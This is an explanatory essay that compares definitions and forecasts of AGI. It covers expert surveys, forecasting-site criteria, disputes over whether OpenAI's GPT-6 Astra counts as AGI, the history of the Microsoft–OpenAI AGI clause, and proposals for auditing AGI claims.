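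An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the two dates in the 2023 survey are 69 years apart, but they suggest several reasons. Before the question about all occupations, respondents estimated when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away. Respondents may also have assumed that occupations include physical work and tasks do not, or answered about adoption despite the instructions. Finally, only the HLMI question told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

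The jobs respondents named are some evidence against the explanation about physical work. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suggests that respondents may have imagined people still working in a few jobs, such as the priesthood, after machines could do every task better. But anyone who reasoned this way would have overlooked the instruction about the advantages of being human. Random subsets of the same researchers answered the two questions, so beliefs about AI can't explain the whole gap.

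Even the HLMI date combines quite different answers from two question formats. Half of the respondents gave a probability for each of several future years, and the other half gave a year for each of several probabilities. In 2023 the 50% date was 34 years away in the first format and 17 in the second. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they weighted them equally to reach 2047.

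The date for occupations also depends on how the answers are processed. A smooth curve is fitted to each person's three answers, and the curves are averaged. In the first format, the furthest year on the list is usually 50 years ahead, but the resulting date, 2116, was 93 years ahead, so it depends partly on the shape of the curves beyond any year those respondents considered. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls.

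The wording of the HLMI question has hardly changed since 2016, so its results are better evidence of changing beliefs. The date moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and by another five years by the end of 2024. Changes in who answered may have affected these results. AI Impacts expanded from two publication venues to six in 2023, though Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect. In the 2024 survey, only about 10% of those invited replied, and researchers at leading AI companies were probably underrepresented. The answers were 21 months old when they were published.

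### Two lists of tests

The forecasting website Metaculus lists tests that a system must pass instead of using phrases such as "every task". It has one question about "weakly general AI" and another about the "first general AI system". *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* summarises both lists, and Longterm Wiki has a copy of the second.

| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
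| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots that pass for human | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Knowledge | At least 90% on Winograd schemas, short language puzzles that require knowledge about the world | At least 75% in every subject of a broad multiple-choice exam, and 90% on average |
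| Problem solving | The 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, from images of the pages | At least 90% on programming problems of the kind used in job interviews |
| Other abilities | Exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assembling a complicated model car from instructions |
| People who can do it | A typical college-educated person, easily | At least some people |

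Both lists require one system to pass every test, so a developer can't submit a separate program for each. On July 26, 2026, the median Metaculus forecast was August 2028 for weakly general AI, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the first general system, from about 1,900.

The median date for weakly general AI was October 18, 2025 when a user of the play-money prediction site Manifold opened the market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* It has since moved almost three years later, even though AI has improved greatly and the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys have moved their own dates earlier.

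Some of the criteria help explain this. One allows no more than nine SAT exams in a system's training data, but a model trained on much of the internet very likely had more, and outsiders can't check. One trader on Manifold bet against weak AGI by 2025 because of the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a single system. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four, because it is the only one in which people try to make the machine fail. None of these obstacles has much to do with whether a system can reason or work as well as a college graduate. Someone also has to run the tests, and an AI company has little to gain from training its best model to play *Montezuma's Revenge*.

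A median can move for two other reasons without any change in beliefs about AI. Once October 2025 had passed without a qualifying system, forecasters had to choose a later date, even if recent progress had impressed them. And as *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) points out, an aggregate forecast can change because different people are forecasting. The medians alone can't separate these effects, so the move from 2025 to 2028 is weak evidence that anyone became more pessimistic about AI.

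It is even harder to tell how beliefs about the first general system have moved. When another Manifold user opened *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, the prediction for that system ran from 2026 to 2047, and the July 2026 median falls well inside this range. The user worried that a rigid model, unable to develop new capabilities on its own, might still pass the question's list of tests. The thousand-trade system could pass if its trades happened to include these tests. But the user planned to judge whether the list had been too weak by whether they felt comfortable calling the winning system AGI, which is a much less precise criterion than the list.

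Even a fixed list leaves some room for judgement. According to a copy of the rules on Manifold, the question about the first general system can be settled by a demonstration, a credible statement from the system's developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses. Another forecasting group, Samotsvety (2023), adopted a harder version of the Turing test, in which the machine competes against a person in the top 5% who can consult experts. Forecasters who expect "a machine that passes the Turing test" may therefore have very different machines in mind.

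### What most of a panel will accept

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and other experts, along with superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers it collected between April 20 and May 11, 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

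- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, judged by 2025 performance.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

This is a very demanding standard. A system that met it in accounting, law and software but fell short in one obscure desk job would not qualify. Neither would a system that a company kept for internal use, or one that did all the work at six times the cost of people. But the definition excludes physical work, which AI Impacts' questions include.

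The institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists. The median answer was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

The condition "if it happens" makes the date earlier. Someone who shared the median expert's views would give AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, so the overall chance by 2050 would be only 40%. The median expert's conditional probability reaches 75% in 2065, so this person's overall probability would reach 50% in the late 2050s. The headline "experts expect AGI by 2050" would leave out the 20% chance that the panel doesn't accept any system as AGI this century.

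Relying on the panel's verdict avoids having to test a machine in every occupation, which nobody could do. But panellists then have to predict their colleagues' opinions as well as what AI will be able to do. A forecaster could believe that a system will meet the definition in 2040 and still answer 2045 because she expects the other panellists to need five more years of evidence.

This kind of question is also easy to misreport. The average expert predicted that 23% of panellists would say the world looked most like a scenario of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, and the institute reported this as an ordinary probability. Readers objected in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, and it later corrected the wording. An expected share is different from a probability. If everyone were certain that exactly 40% of the panel would accept a system as AGI, the expected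 share would be 40%, but the probability of a majority would be zero.

The institute also gives two versions of its own definition. A footnote to the same article describes AGI as a commercial system that exceeds "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best person is harder than beating someone at the 90th percentile, but doing so on "the vast majority" of tasks overall is easier than on 90% of the tasks in every occupation. Readers who saw only the footnote might give a different date from those who saw the full criteria.

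The panel expected a narrower milestone much sooner. The institute asked when an AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take human experts at least eight hours, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028, about 20 years before their dates for AGI. So some of the apparent disagreement between people who expect major changes in AI within a few years and people who expect AGI around 2050 may arise because they are forecasting different events.

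### Replacing AGI with an automated coder

Some forecasters now prefer a narrower milestone to AGI. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) reports that Henry Papadatos, head of the non-profit SaferAI, thinks the term "AGI" made more sense when AI systems only played games like chess and Go, and has lost that meaning now that systems are already fairly general.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, focuses on the "automated coder". This is an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group also forecasts a later milestone that it treats as AGI, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

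In August 2026 the group estimated when the automated coder would arrive in three ways, by extrapolating METR's measurements, AI companies' revenue and "coding uplift", which is how much AI speeds up software engineers. All three gave similar dates. In the simplest version of the uplift method, the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI already made engineers twice as fast, that the excess doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which would take about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and put the automated coder in May 2028.

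In this model, raising the uplift required for an automated coder to 32, the figure from the group's full model, would delay the date by less than four months. If AI currently made engineers only 4% faster, which Kokotajlo considers roughly a lower bound, the date would be almost two years later. The forecast therefore depends less on the exact threshold than on measurements of what AI can do now. Exponential growth makes the threshold less important here, whereas a small increase in the threshold doubled the wait in Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey.

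The milestone is less precise than the arithmetic makes it look, because no company is likely to face this choice. An outsider would have to guess what a company would do, and the company might have reasons to exaggerate. The milestone is also much narrower than AGI, since a system could replace every programmer at an AI company and still be useless to a hospital.

Since August 2026, the group's forecasts have also assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. Before that, the group had not made clear whether its dates allowed for such delays, and some of its forecasters had explicitly assumed that they did not. Someone who expected strict regulation could therefore agree with every technical estimate and still expect an automated coder years later than the group does.

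Forecast dates move even when the milestone is narrow. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation about three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because it predicted a smaller AI speedup to research before that point. During 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their dates earlier. By November, the group had published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites. Zvi disagrees in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, giving less than a 50% chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027. The group's revisions mostly reflect new evidence and new models, so clearer wording would not have prevented them.

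### How much of the spread comes from wording?

In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026), Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2034. He separately estimates a 50% chance that it will take less than ten years for AI to actually do half of those jobs. A definition that required this adoption would move his date from 2034 to roughly 2044 without any change in his beliefs about AI.

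| Forecast | What has to happen | When people answered | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, occupations | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | December 2024 | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most panellists agree that AI beats top professionals in every desk job | April to May 2026 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, tasks | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | December 2024 | 2042 |
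| Astral Codex Ten | AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | June 2026 | 2034 |
| Metaculus, first general system | One system passes the harder list of tests | July 2026 | October 2032 |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One system passes the easier list of tests | July 2026 | August 2028 |
| AI Futures Project, simple model | An AI company would give up its engineers before its AI | August 2026 | About May 2028 |

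Definitions don't account for the whole 70-year range of dates, because the forecasts also came from different people, at different times, and assumed different conditions. The effect of wording is clearest in comparisons within one group. Changing the wording moved the date by 56 years in AI Impacts' latest survey and by 25 years in Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey. Experts and superforecasters on the institute's panel differed by only three years when they answered the same question. Wording can therefore matter more than who is answering, although a panel that included the AI Futures Project's forecasters might disagree more.

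These surveys and forecasts don't help show which definition of AGI is right. The surveys gave respondents a definition and asked for a date, so the answers don't show whether respondents thought the definition was good. A definition also isn't better because it gives an earlier date or because more forecasters agree on the date. Forecasters could all agree on when a machine will pass the SAT without thinking that passing would make it generally intelligent.

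Forecasters' accuracy so far also gives little reason to prefer earlier or later dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later did about equally well at predicting AI progress in 2025.

### Why few people forecast adaptation

None of the main questions uses a pure adaptation definition. "Every task" arguably includes learning a new trade, but respondents don't have to consider it separately. The *Montezuma's Revenge* test comes closer because it limits how much experience the system may have, which is consistent with Chollet's definition. But it is only one item on a list, and developers can prepare for a single famous game.

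AI Impacts has asked about two other milestones of this kind. In the first, an AI beats novices at half of a set of Atari games after 20 minutes of play. In the second, an AI spends time in a virtual world and then writes the equations that govern that world, which is a fairly literal test of finding patterns in an unfamiliar environment. In 2023, respondents expected the first within ten years and the second in about 12. But these were two of 39 tasks in the survey, and AI Impacts did not ask whether a system that could do them would be generally intelligent.

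The website Cybernews came closest to including adaptation in a definition of AGI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. About 22% said AGI already existed and another 24% expected it within two years, so the median answer was three to five years away. This is much earlier than the dates from AI Impacts. The requirement to adapt is probably not the reason, since adding a requirement can only make a definition harder to meet. The looser phrase "a wide range" and nearly two more years of progress are likelier explanations. The sample was also small.

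Competence wordings dominate, probably in part because many people who use forecasts want to know about jobs, productivity or military power. A competence question is also easier to write, because whoever poses it can name an exam or a list of occupations today and check the results in ten years.

The tasks in an adaptation question have to be new to developers too, so the question's writer can't name them far in advance and would have to specify how someone will choose them later. For example, the writer could ask when a model will first learn ten unfamiliar jobs as quickly as trained adults do, and have an independent committee choose the jobs after the model's release. Forecasters would then have to predict both what the committee will consider unfamiliar and how well the model will learn.

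## Disputes over whether AGI has arrived

Some people think AGI already exists, so to them the forecasts are irrelevant. Their claims show how the definitions apply to real systems.

As Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig of Stanford University announced in a 2023 essay that AGI had arrived. They argued that the language models of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions, so he considers a pocket calculator superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models barely articulate but general. He thinks language is special because predicting text requires so much knowledge of the world, and a system that has mastered language can go on to many other tasks.

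This definition is based on competence and sets a very low standard. Agüera y Arcas says that the set of things people could ask a model to do "becomes open-ended". But a model can respond badly to any request, so judges would still have to decide how good an answer must be to count. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, sets a much higher standard based on learning, so the two could disagree about whether a model is AGI even if they agreed about everything it does. Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet and would learn better than people do from far less text.

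### The argument in *Nature*

In early 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at UC San Diego argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level general intelligence. Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that they had discussed the question for a year across philosophy, linguistics, computer science and data science. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" there are now "artificial systems that are generally intelligent".

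Their argument depends on holding machines to the same standard as people, who don't have to be perfect or good at everything to be considered intelligent. The four therefore ask for enough breadth and depth across many domains, and they think current language models have both. They also think Alan Turing, who in 1950 proposed judging machines by their conversation, would have been satisfied. This is again a competence definition, since all the evidence concerns what the models do. It is more demanding than Agüera y Arcas's because it requires depth as well as breadth, but how much of each is enough is still a matter of judgement.

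Gary Marcus published one of the replies with Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro. Their preprint, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, accepts that language models are fluent, do well on benchmarks and have sometimes solved open problems in mathematics, but disputes what this proves. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus says claims that AGI has arrived confuse benchmark performance, which developers can often game, with real-world flexibility, which he regards as historically central to AGI. Flexibility is central to Voss's definition and partly so to Goertzel and Pennachin's, but much less so to Gubrud's, which was about doing industrial and military jobs.

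The reply soon gained some experimental support, when the best models of March 2026 failed almost completely at the games in ARC-AGI-3. Later models and better harnesses weakened this evidence, but it still illustrates how a model can be broadly competent and still fail a simple test of adaptation.

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, objects to comparing people and models only by their outputs. He argues that nobody fully understands how the human mind produces its behaviour, whereas people designed language models and know their basic mechanism, the statistical optimisation of token prediction (a token is a word or part of a word). He thinks this mechanism explains the models' behaviour without appealing to intelligence. To establish AGI, in his view, someone would have to show that a system's known mechanism could not fully account for what it does.

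If neuroscientists one day fully explained the human brain, people would fail this standard too, despite being no less intelligent than before. It also seems impossible for any machine to pass, because whatever a machine does results from some mechanism. "Token prediction" describes how a model was trained much better than it explains how the model solves a particular equation, just as natural selection explains why people have brains but not how they do long division.

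Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the *Nature* argument to functionalism, the theory that mental states are defined by what they do rather than what they are made of. People who reject functionalism can reasonably hold that a model might behave as if it thinks without actually thinking. But a definition of AGI based on competence doesn't depend on functionalism, because an employer can judge that a system does a wide range of work well without having an opinion about whether it thinks. Morris and colleagues take the same approach.

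*Turing cycles* (2026) points out that the *Nature* piece moves from "general intelligence" to "Artificial General Intelligence" as if the terms meant the same thing. The difference matters because "AGI" now carries many other expectations. Someone could accept that a model has human-like general intelligence, at least to some degree, but deny that it outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

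### September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. At the launch, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and that "it might be about this model", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. He was more definite in an interview, where he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." But he also wrote that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one", as Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) reports.

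A claim that covers three successive models does not depend on any particular threshold between them. Outsiders also can't test the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI later abandoned its planned release over safety concerns, according to Live Science. The company was more cautious than its president. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* says the launch materials did not formally claim AGI, and Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026) says Brockman left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified.

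On September 6, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Fortune (2026) reports that he credited Astra and the 100,000 Nvidia chips used to train it. He promised 400,000 more in the same announcement, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

Huang had already said "We've achieved AGI" in March (Kahn, 2026). His evidence then was the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw (TechSpot, 2026). If he was right in March, AGI can't have arrived with Astra in September, unless he had changed what he meant by the term.

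He had suggested a much clearer standard in March 2024. TRT World quotes his guess that within five years AI would "do well on every single one" of any list of tests people could give the industry. Astra does not clearly meet that standard. It scored 97.6% on a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a multi-step workflow.

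Marcus objected that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition, and called the announcement "an effort at a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". He also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Huang obviously does, since Nvidia sells AI chips, and this is a good reason to ask him for evidence but not to think he is wrong. The missing definition is the more serious problem, because without one nobody can say what evidence would count for or against his claim.

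### The AGI Society's comparison

On September 10 the AGI Society, which represents the research community that grew up around the term, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), a report on both men's claims. It found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. It therefore compared Astra with tests that researchers had already proposed, from Turing's imitation game to ARC-AGI-3, and noted that no test for AGI is generally accepted.

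The report found evidence that Astra has several parts of general intelligence, but nobody had directly tested it for others. The report could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something its designers can't explain. Applying that evidence to Astra is reasonable if Astra is at least as good as its predecessors in every relevant way.

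The AGI Society was also careful about which system deserved credit. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had then helped to formalise and verify it. The proof, which still needed independent scrutiny, is evidence of what OpenAI can build, but only the formalising and checking are evidence of what Astra can do. Adding up the best results of several models would describe a range of abilities that no single model has shown.

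### Ten tasks from Marcus and Brundage

Marcus did offer a standard of his own. He and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had chosen ten tasks for a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027:

- Follow a new film, including its plot twists and its characters' motives.
- Do the same for a new novel.
- Write short biographies without making things up.
- Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours.
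- Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
- Write more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs.
- Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.
- Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar.
- Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.
- Turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into symbols that a computer can check.

The two regarded success on at least eight as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Marcus estimated that Astra met one or two and concluded that it fell short "by conventional definitions".

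The list is not a conventional definition, though, and hardly any person could pass it. Three of the ten tasks require prize-winning writing or discoveries, so a system would have to complete at least one of them to reach eight. Chen and his colleagues would presumably object that general intelligence does not require genius.

Most of the other tasks are better tests of ordinary ability, but people could also disagree about whether Astra has passed them. Its work on the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the last task, although formalising one proof doesn't show that it can formalise arbitrary proofs. Its success at unfamiliar grid games is relevant to the video-game task, but commercial games are far more complex. The list gives less detail than ARC-AGI-3 about how to run such tests, so another judge could easily reach a different count from Marcus's.

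### Definitions applied to Astra

The consultancy Forrester reached the opposite conclusion from Marcus. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026) says that Astra, at least in the right harness, meets the definition the firm had published 13 months earlier, and puts it at the first of four stages. Publishing the definition first counts in Forrester's favour, because the firm couldn't adjust it to fit Astra. But Forrester both wrote and applied the definition, and it sells advice on how companies should respond to AGI.

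Goertzel, who had tried Astra, was less impressed. He told Musser that it only did faster what he could already do on his own, and that it lacked a creative spark. The first complaint would not count against Astra under most competence definitions, since a machine that could do everything Goertzel can do would be very capable.

Several verdicts below are inferences from what a definition requires, because nobody has formally applied that definition to Astra.

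| Definition or test | Verdict on Astra | Source of the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Generality through language (Agüera y Arcas) | Met | Inferred from his view that the first large language models were already general |
| Breadth and depth by human standards (Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues) | Met | Inferred from their verdict on earlier models |
| Forrester's definition | Met | Forrester |
| Eight of the ten Marcus–Brundage tasks | Not met | Marcus's estimate of one or two, in Business Today |
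| Nilsson's employment test | Not met | Inferred, because paid work includes physical jobs and Astra is software |
| Turing's imitation game | Not tested | AGI Society, which cites only earlier GPT models |
| The AGI Score | Not tested | Hendrycks and colleagues give scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 |
| "Competent AGI" | Undecidable for now | Inferred, because Morris and colleagues supply no benchmark or exact pass mark |
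| Chollet's definition | Undecided | ARC Prize, which does not treat success on its games as proof |
| OpenAI's charter | Undecided | Inferred from the scores in Business Standard |
| Universal intelligence | Undecidable | Inferred, because nobody can compute the score |

The charter's definition is the obvious one for judging a claim by OpenAI's president. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. Astra also scored 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks. These results suggest a useful and fairly autonomous system, but they don't show how well workers would do on the same tasks, so 59.3% could be far above or far below the average professional's score. Neither test covers most of the economy.

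Testing Astra on the ten abilities in the AGI Score would fill some of the gaps in the table, and would cost very little compared with training it. It would also show whether Astra can store long-term memories, which GPT-5 could not.

### A contract that depended on AGI

Microsoft and OpenAI had a much stronger reason than Brockman or Huang to define AGI precisely. For years their partnership included a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how that clause changed.

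When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". OpenAI's charter defined AGI in terms of "most economically valuable work", which is a poor basis for a contract. OpenAI would benefit if AGI were declared early and Microsoft if it were declared late, and each could defend its own interpretation of the definition. Bostrom joked to TRT World that, in practice, AGI might be whatever level of intelligence led OpenAI to end its obligations to Microsoft.

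In December 2024, *The Information* reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI more concretely. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors could receive, about $100 billion.

The $100 billion profit threshold is a bad definition of intelligence, although it looks far more precise than the charter because accountants can measure profit. A company could earn that much from a narrow program that found one extremely valuable drug, and a generally intelligent system that its owner gave away would earn nothing. The reported wording also isn't fully precise, because it refers to the *ability* to generate profits. If a system hadn't yet earned the money, the companies would have to agree on a forecast of its sales. The threshold makes more sense as a way to protect investors, who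 could expect their returns before AGI counted as achieved under the agreement.

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI. Its rights to confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first, so these rights no longer depended entirely on the panel's decision. A panel can settle a dispute without a perfect definition, much as a court can decide whether someone drove "carelessly", but neither company could be sure of the decision in advance.

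In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that their contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged, but they abandoned both in April. OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27 that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and that Microsoft would keep a non-exclusive licence through 2032. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts the payments at 20% of revenue, now subject to a cap. The Decoder also reports that the AGI clause is gone.

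Each attempt to make the clause more reliable moved it further from the idea of intelligence. The profit threshold replaced a judgement about ability with one about money, and the final agreement uses dates, which nobody can dispute. The timing was fortunate for both companies, because Brockman said "we're there" just over four months later. Under the October terms, OpenAI would have had to decide whether to formally declare AGI, and a panel might have had to decide whether Brockman was right.

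### Auditing a claim before accepting it

Aguilera Briones, whose preprint appeared in June 2026, proposes a procedure for handling claims like these. It asks which definition a claim depends on, how suitable that definition is for public verdicts, and who controls it. He scores definitions on five criteria:

- **Operationalisability:** whether competent people could agree on the result of a test based on the definition.
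- **Generality:** whether it requires breadth across domains fixed in advance, or success in conditions the system was not prepared for.
- **Autonomy:** whether it says if a system must set its own goals. Saying "no" is as acceptable as saying "yes", but silence is not.
- **Reference standard:** whether it specifies the people or the level that a system must match.
- **Stability:** whether the same rule keeps its meaning over time and nobody can change it after seeing the results.

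| Type of definition | Operational | General | Autonomy | Standard | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than people at chosen tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic, such as OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Psychometric, such as the AGI Score | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
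| Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

He does not add these up, because a total would hide the disagreements he wants to expose. He also records separately who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies it, whether anyone can appeal, and who may revise it. A definition is not wrong just because someone has an interest in it, and he does not assume that people act on their interests.

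He tries the procedure on a typical claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many individual tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he finds that only the first type of definition could support the claim, and only if people accepted the chosen tasks as broad enough. The psychometric definition also uses a well-educated adult as its standard, but it requires the full range of that adult's abilities, and GPT-5 fell short because it lacked long-term memory storage. The comparison with a well-educated adult therefore makes the claim seem to meet the psychometric definition, although it relies on the less demanding first type.

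A supporter could reply that the demanding definitions set the bar too high for systems that already do much of what educated adults are paid for. Aguilera Briones accepts that this reply has merit, but he thinks it supports choosing a different definition, and that people should do so openly.

The procedure works well on the claims of September 2026, mostly because it would stop them at the first step. Brockman and Huang named no definition, so their claims could not be scored. The procedure also applies to their critics, such as Marcus, who both helped write the ten tasks and estimated how many of them Astra met.

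The scores are less reliable. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the scoring rules and did all the scoring. He acknowledges that independent raters have not yet tested the method. His high marks for operationalisability are generous, because no ARC-AGI score counts as proof of AGI and the AGI Score has no fixed set of questions.

The verdicts also go out of date quickly. His evidence about adaptation includes a 2025 result on ARC-AGI-2 that newer models had far surpassed by July 2026. He ties every verdict to its date, but anyone who used the procedure as a public standard would have to keep repeating it, which would require funding.

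He hopes governments will do some of this work. If a country adopts a company's definition in its laws, the company can influence when those laws apply, so he wants public institutions to be able to challenge such definitions and certify results themselves. Because a national government could misuse this power as easily as a company could, he also asks for public scrutiny and review by courts or other bodies.

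### Vagueness close to the target

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on advanced AI, expects definitions to cause more trouble as AI improves. He told TRT World that differences between definitions did not matter much when AGI was very far away, but that "details of the terrain come into view" as people get closer.

The history of the Microsoft contract fits this well. In 2019 the companies could leave AGI loosely defined because nobody expected to have to decide soon whether it had arrived. By 2025 they wanted a panel to decide, and by 2026 they wanted the term removed from the agreement. Many vague words cause similar disputes over borderline cases. People argue about whether a 17-year-old is an adult, but not about whether a newborn or a 50-year-old is.

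If vagueness were the only problem, more capable AI systems would eventually resolve it. A system that is a borderline case this year may have a successor that clearly qualifies. This may happen with competence definitions, because a sufficiently capable system would pass under almost any reasonable choice of tasks and pass mark.

But much of the disagreement over AGI is about what to measure, and more progress along one dimension won't settle that. If later models become excellent at every existing job but still need the whole internet to learn from, Agüera y Arcas would regard them as even better examples of AGI, while Bach would still find them lacking. Aguilera Briones describes three leading definitions as "three quantities" rather than three estimates of one quantity. A system that did all the jobs and also learned new ones quickly from little data would satisfy both camps, so Bostrom's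 view may turn out right in the end. But his view is less useful for judging a system such as Astra, which is further along some dimensions than others.

### Dropping the term

In *The Myth of AGI*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender (2025) argue against taking the idea of AGI seriously. They call it "a vague signifier" that helps technology companies attract money and avoid accountability, and they argue that its definitions mostly suit the interests of the people trying to build it. They also object to its use in politics, where promises of AGI have helped to justify huge investments and limits on regulation. They advise anyone who hears such a promise to ask which social problems the speaker wants to cover up.

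The contract is good evidence for part of their case, because the meaning of AGI in it changed with the companies' commercial needs. Huang's two announcements are also consistent with that case. But a concept can be precise and useful even when people with a financial stake use it. Drug companies, for example, have a financial interest in calling their medicines effective, and the usual response is to demand independent trials, not to stop using the word.

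Hanna and Bender also describe a chatbot as a program proficient only at predicting words from other words. That describes the training task but is a poor guide to what a model can do. By September 2026, people were using a language model to write software, play unfamiliar games and check proofs. Someone who rejects the term "AGI" still needs a way to describe how much broader this system's abilities are than a chess program's.

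Other critics would replace the term with something more specific. Goldfeder and colleagues prefer "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which has its own problems of definition, while the AI Futures Project forecasts an "automated coder". OpenAI's safety framework is a more practical example, since the company could apply it to Astra without first deciding whether Astra was AGI. It classed Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity because the model could find unknown vulnerabilities and build working attacks largely by itself, and it restricted access to Astra's most dangerous abilities to a small group of vetted users. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist was calling for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, which also did not depend on calling any system AGI.

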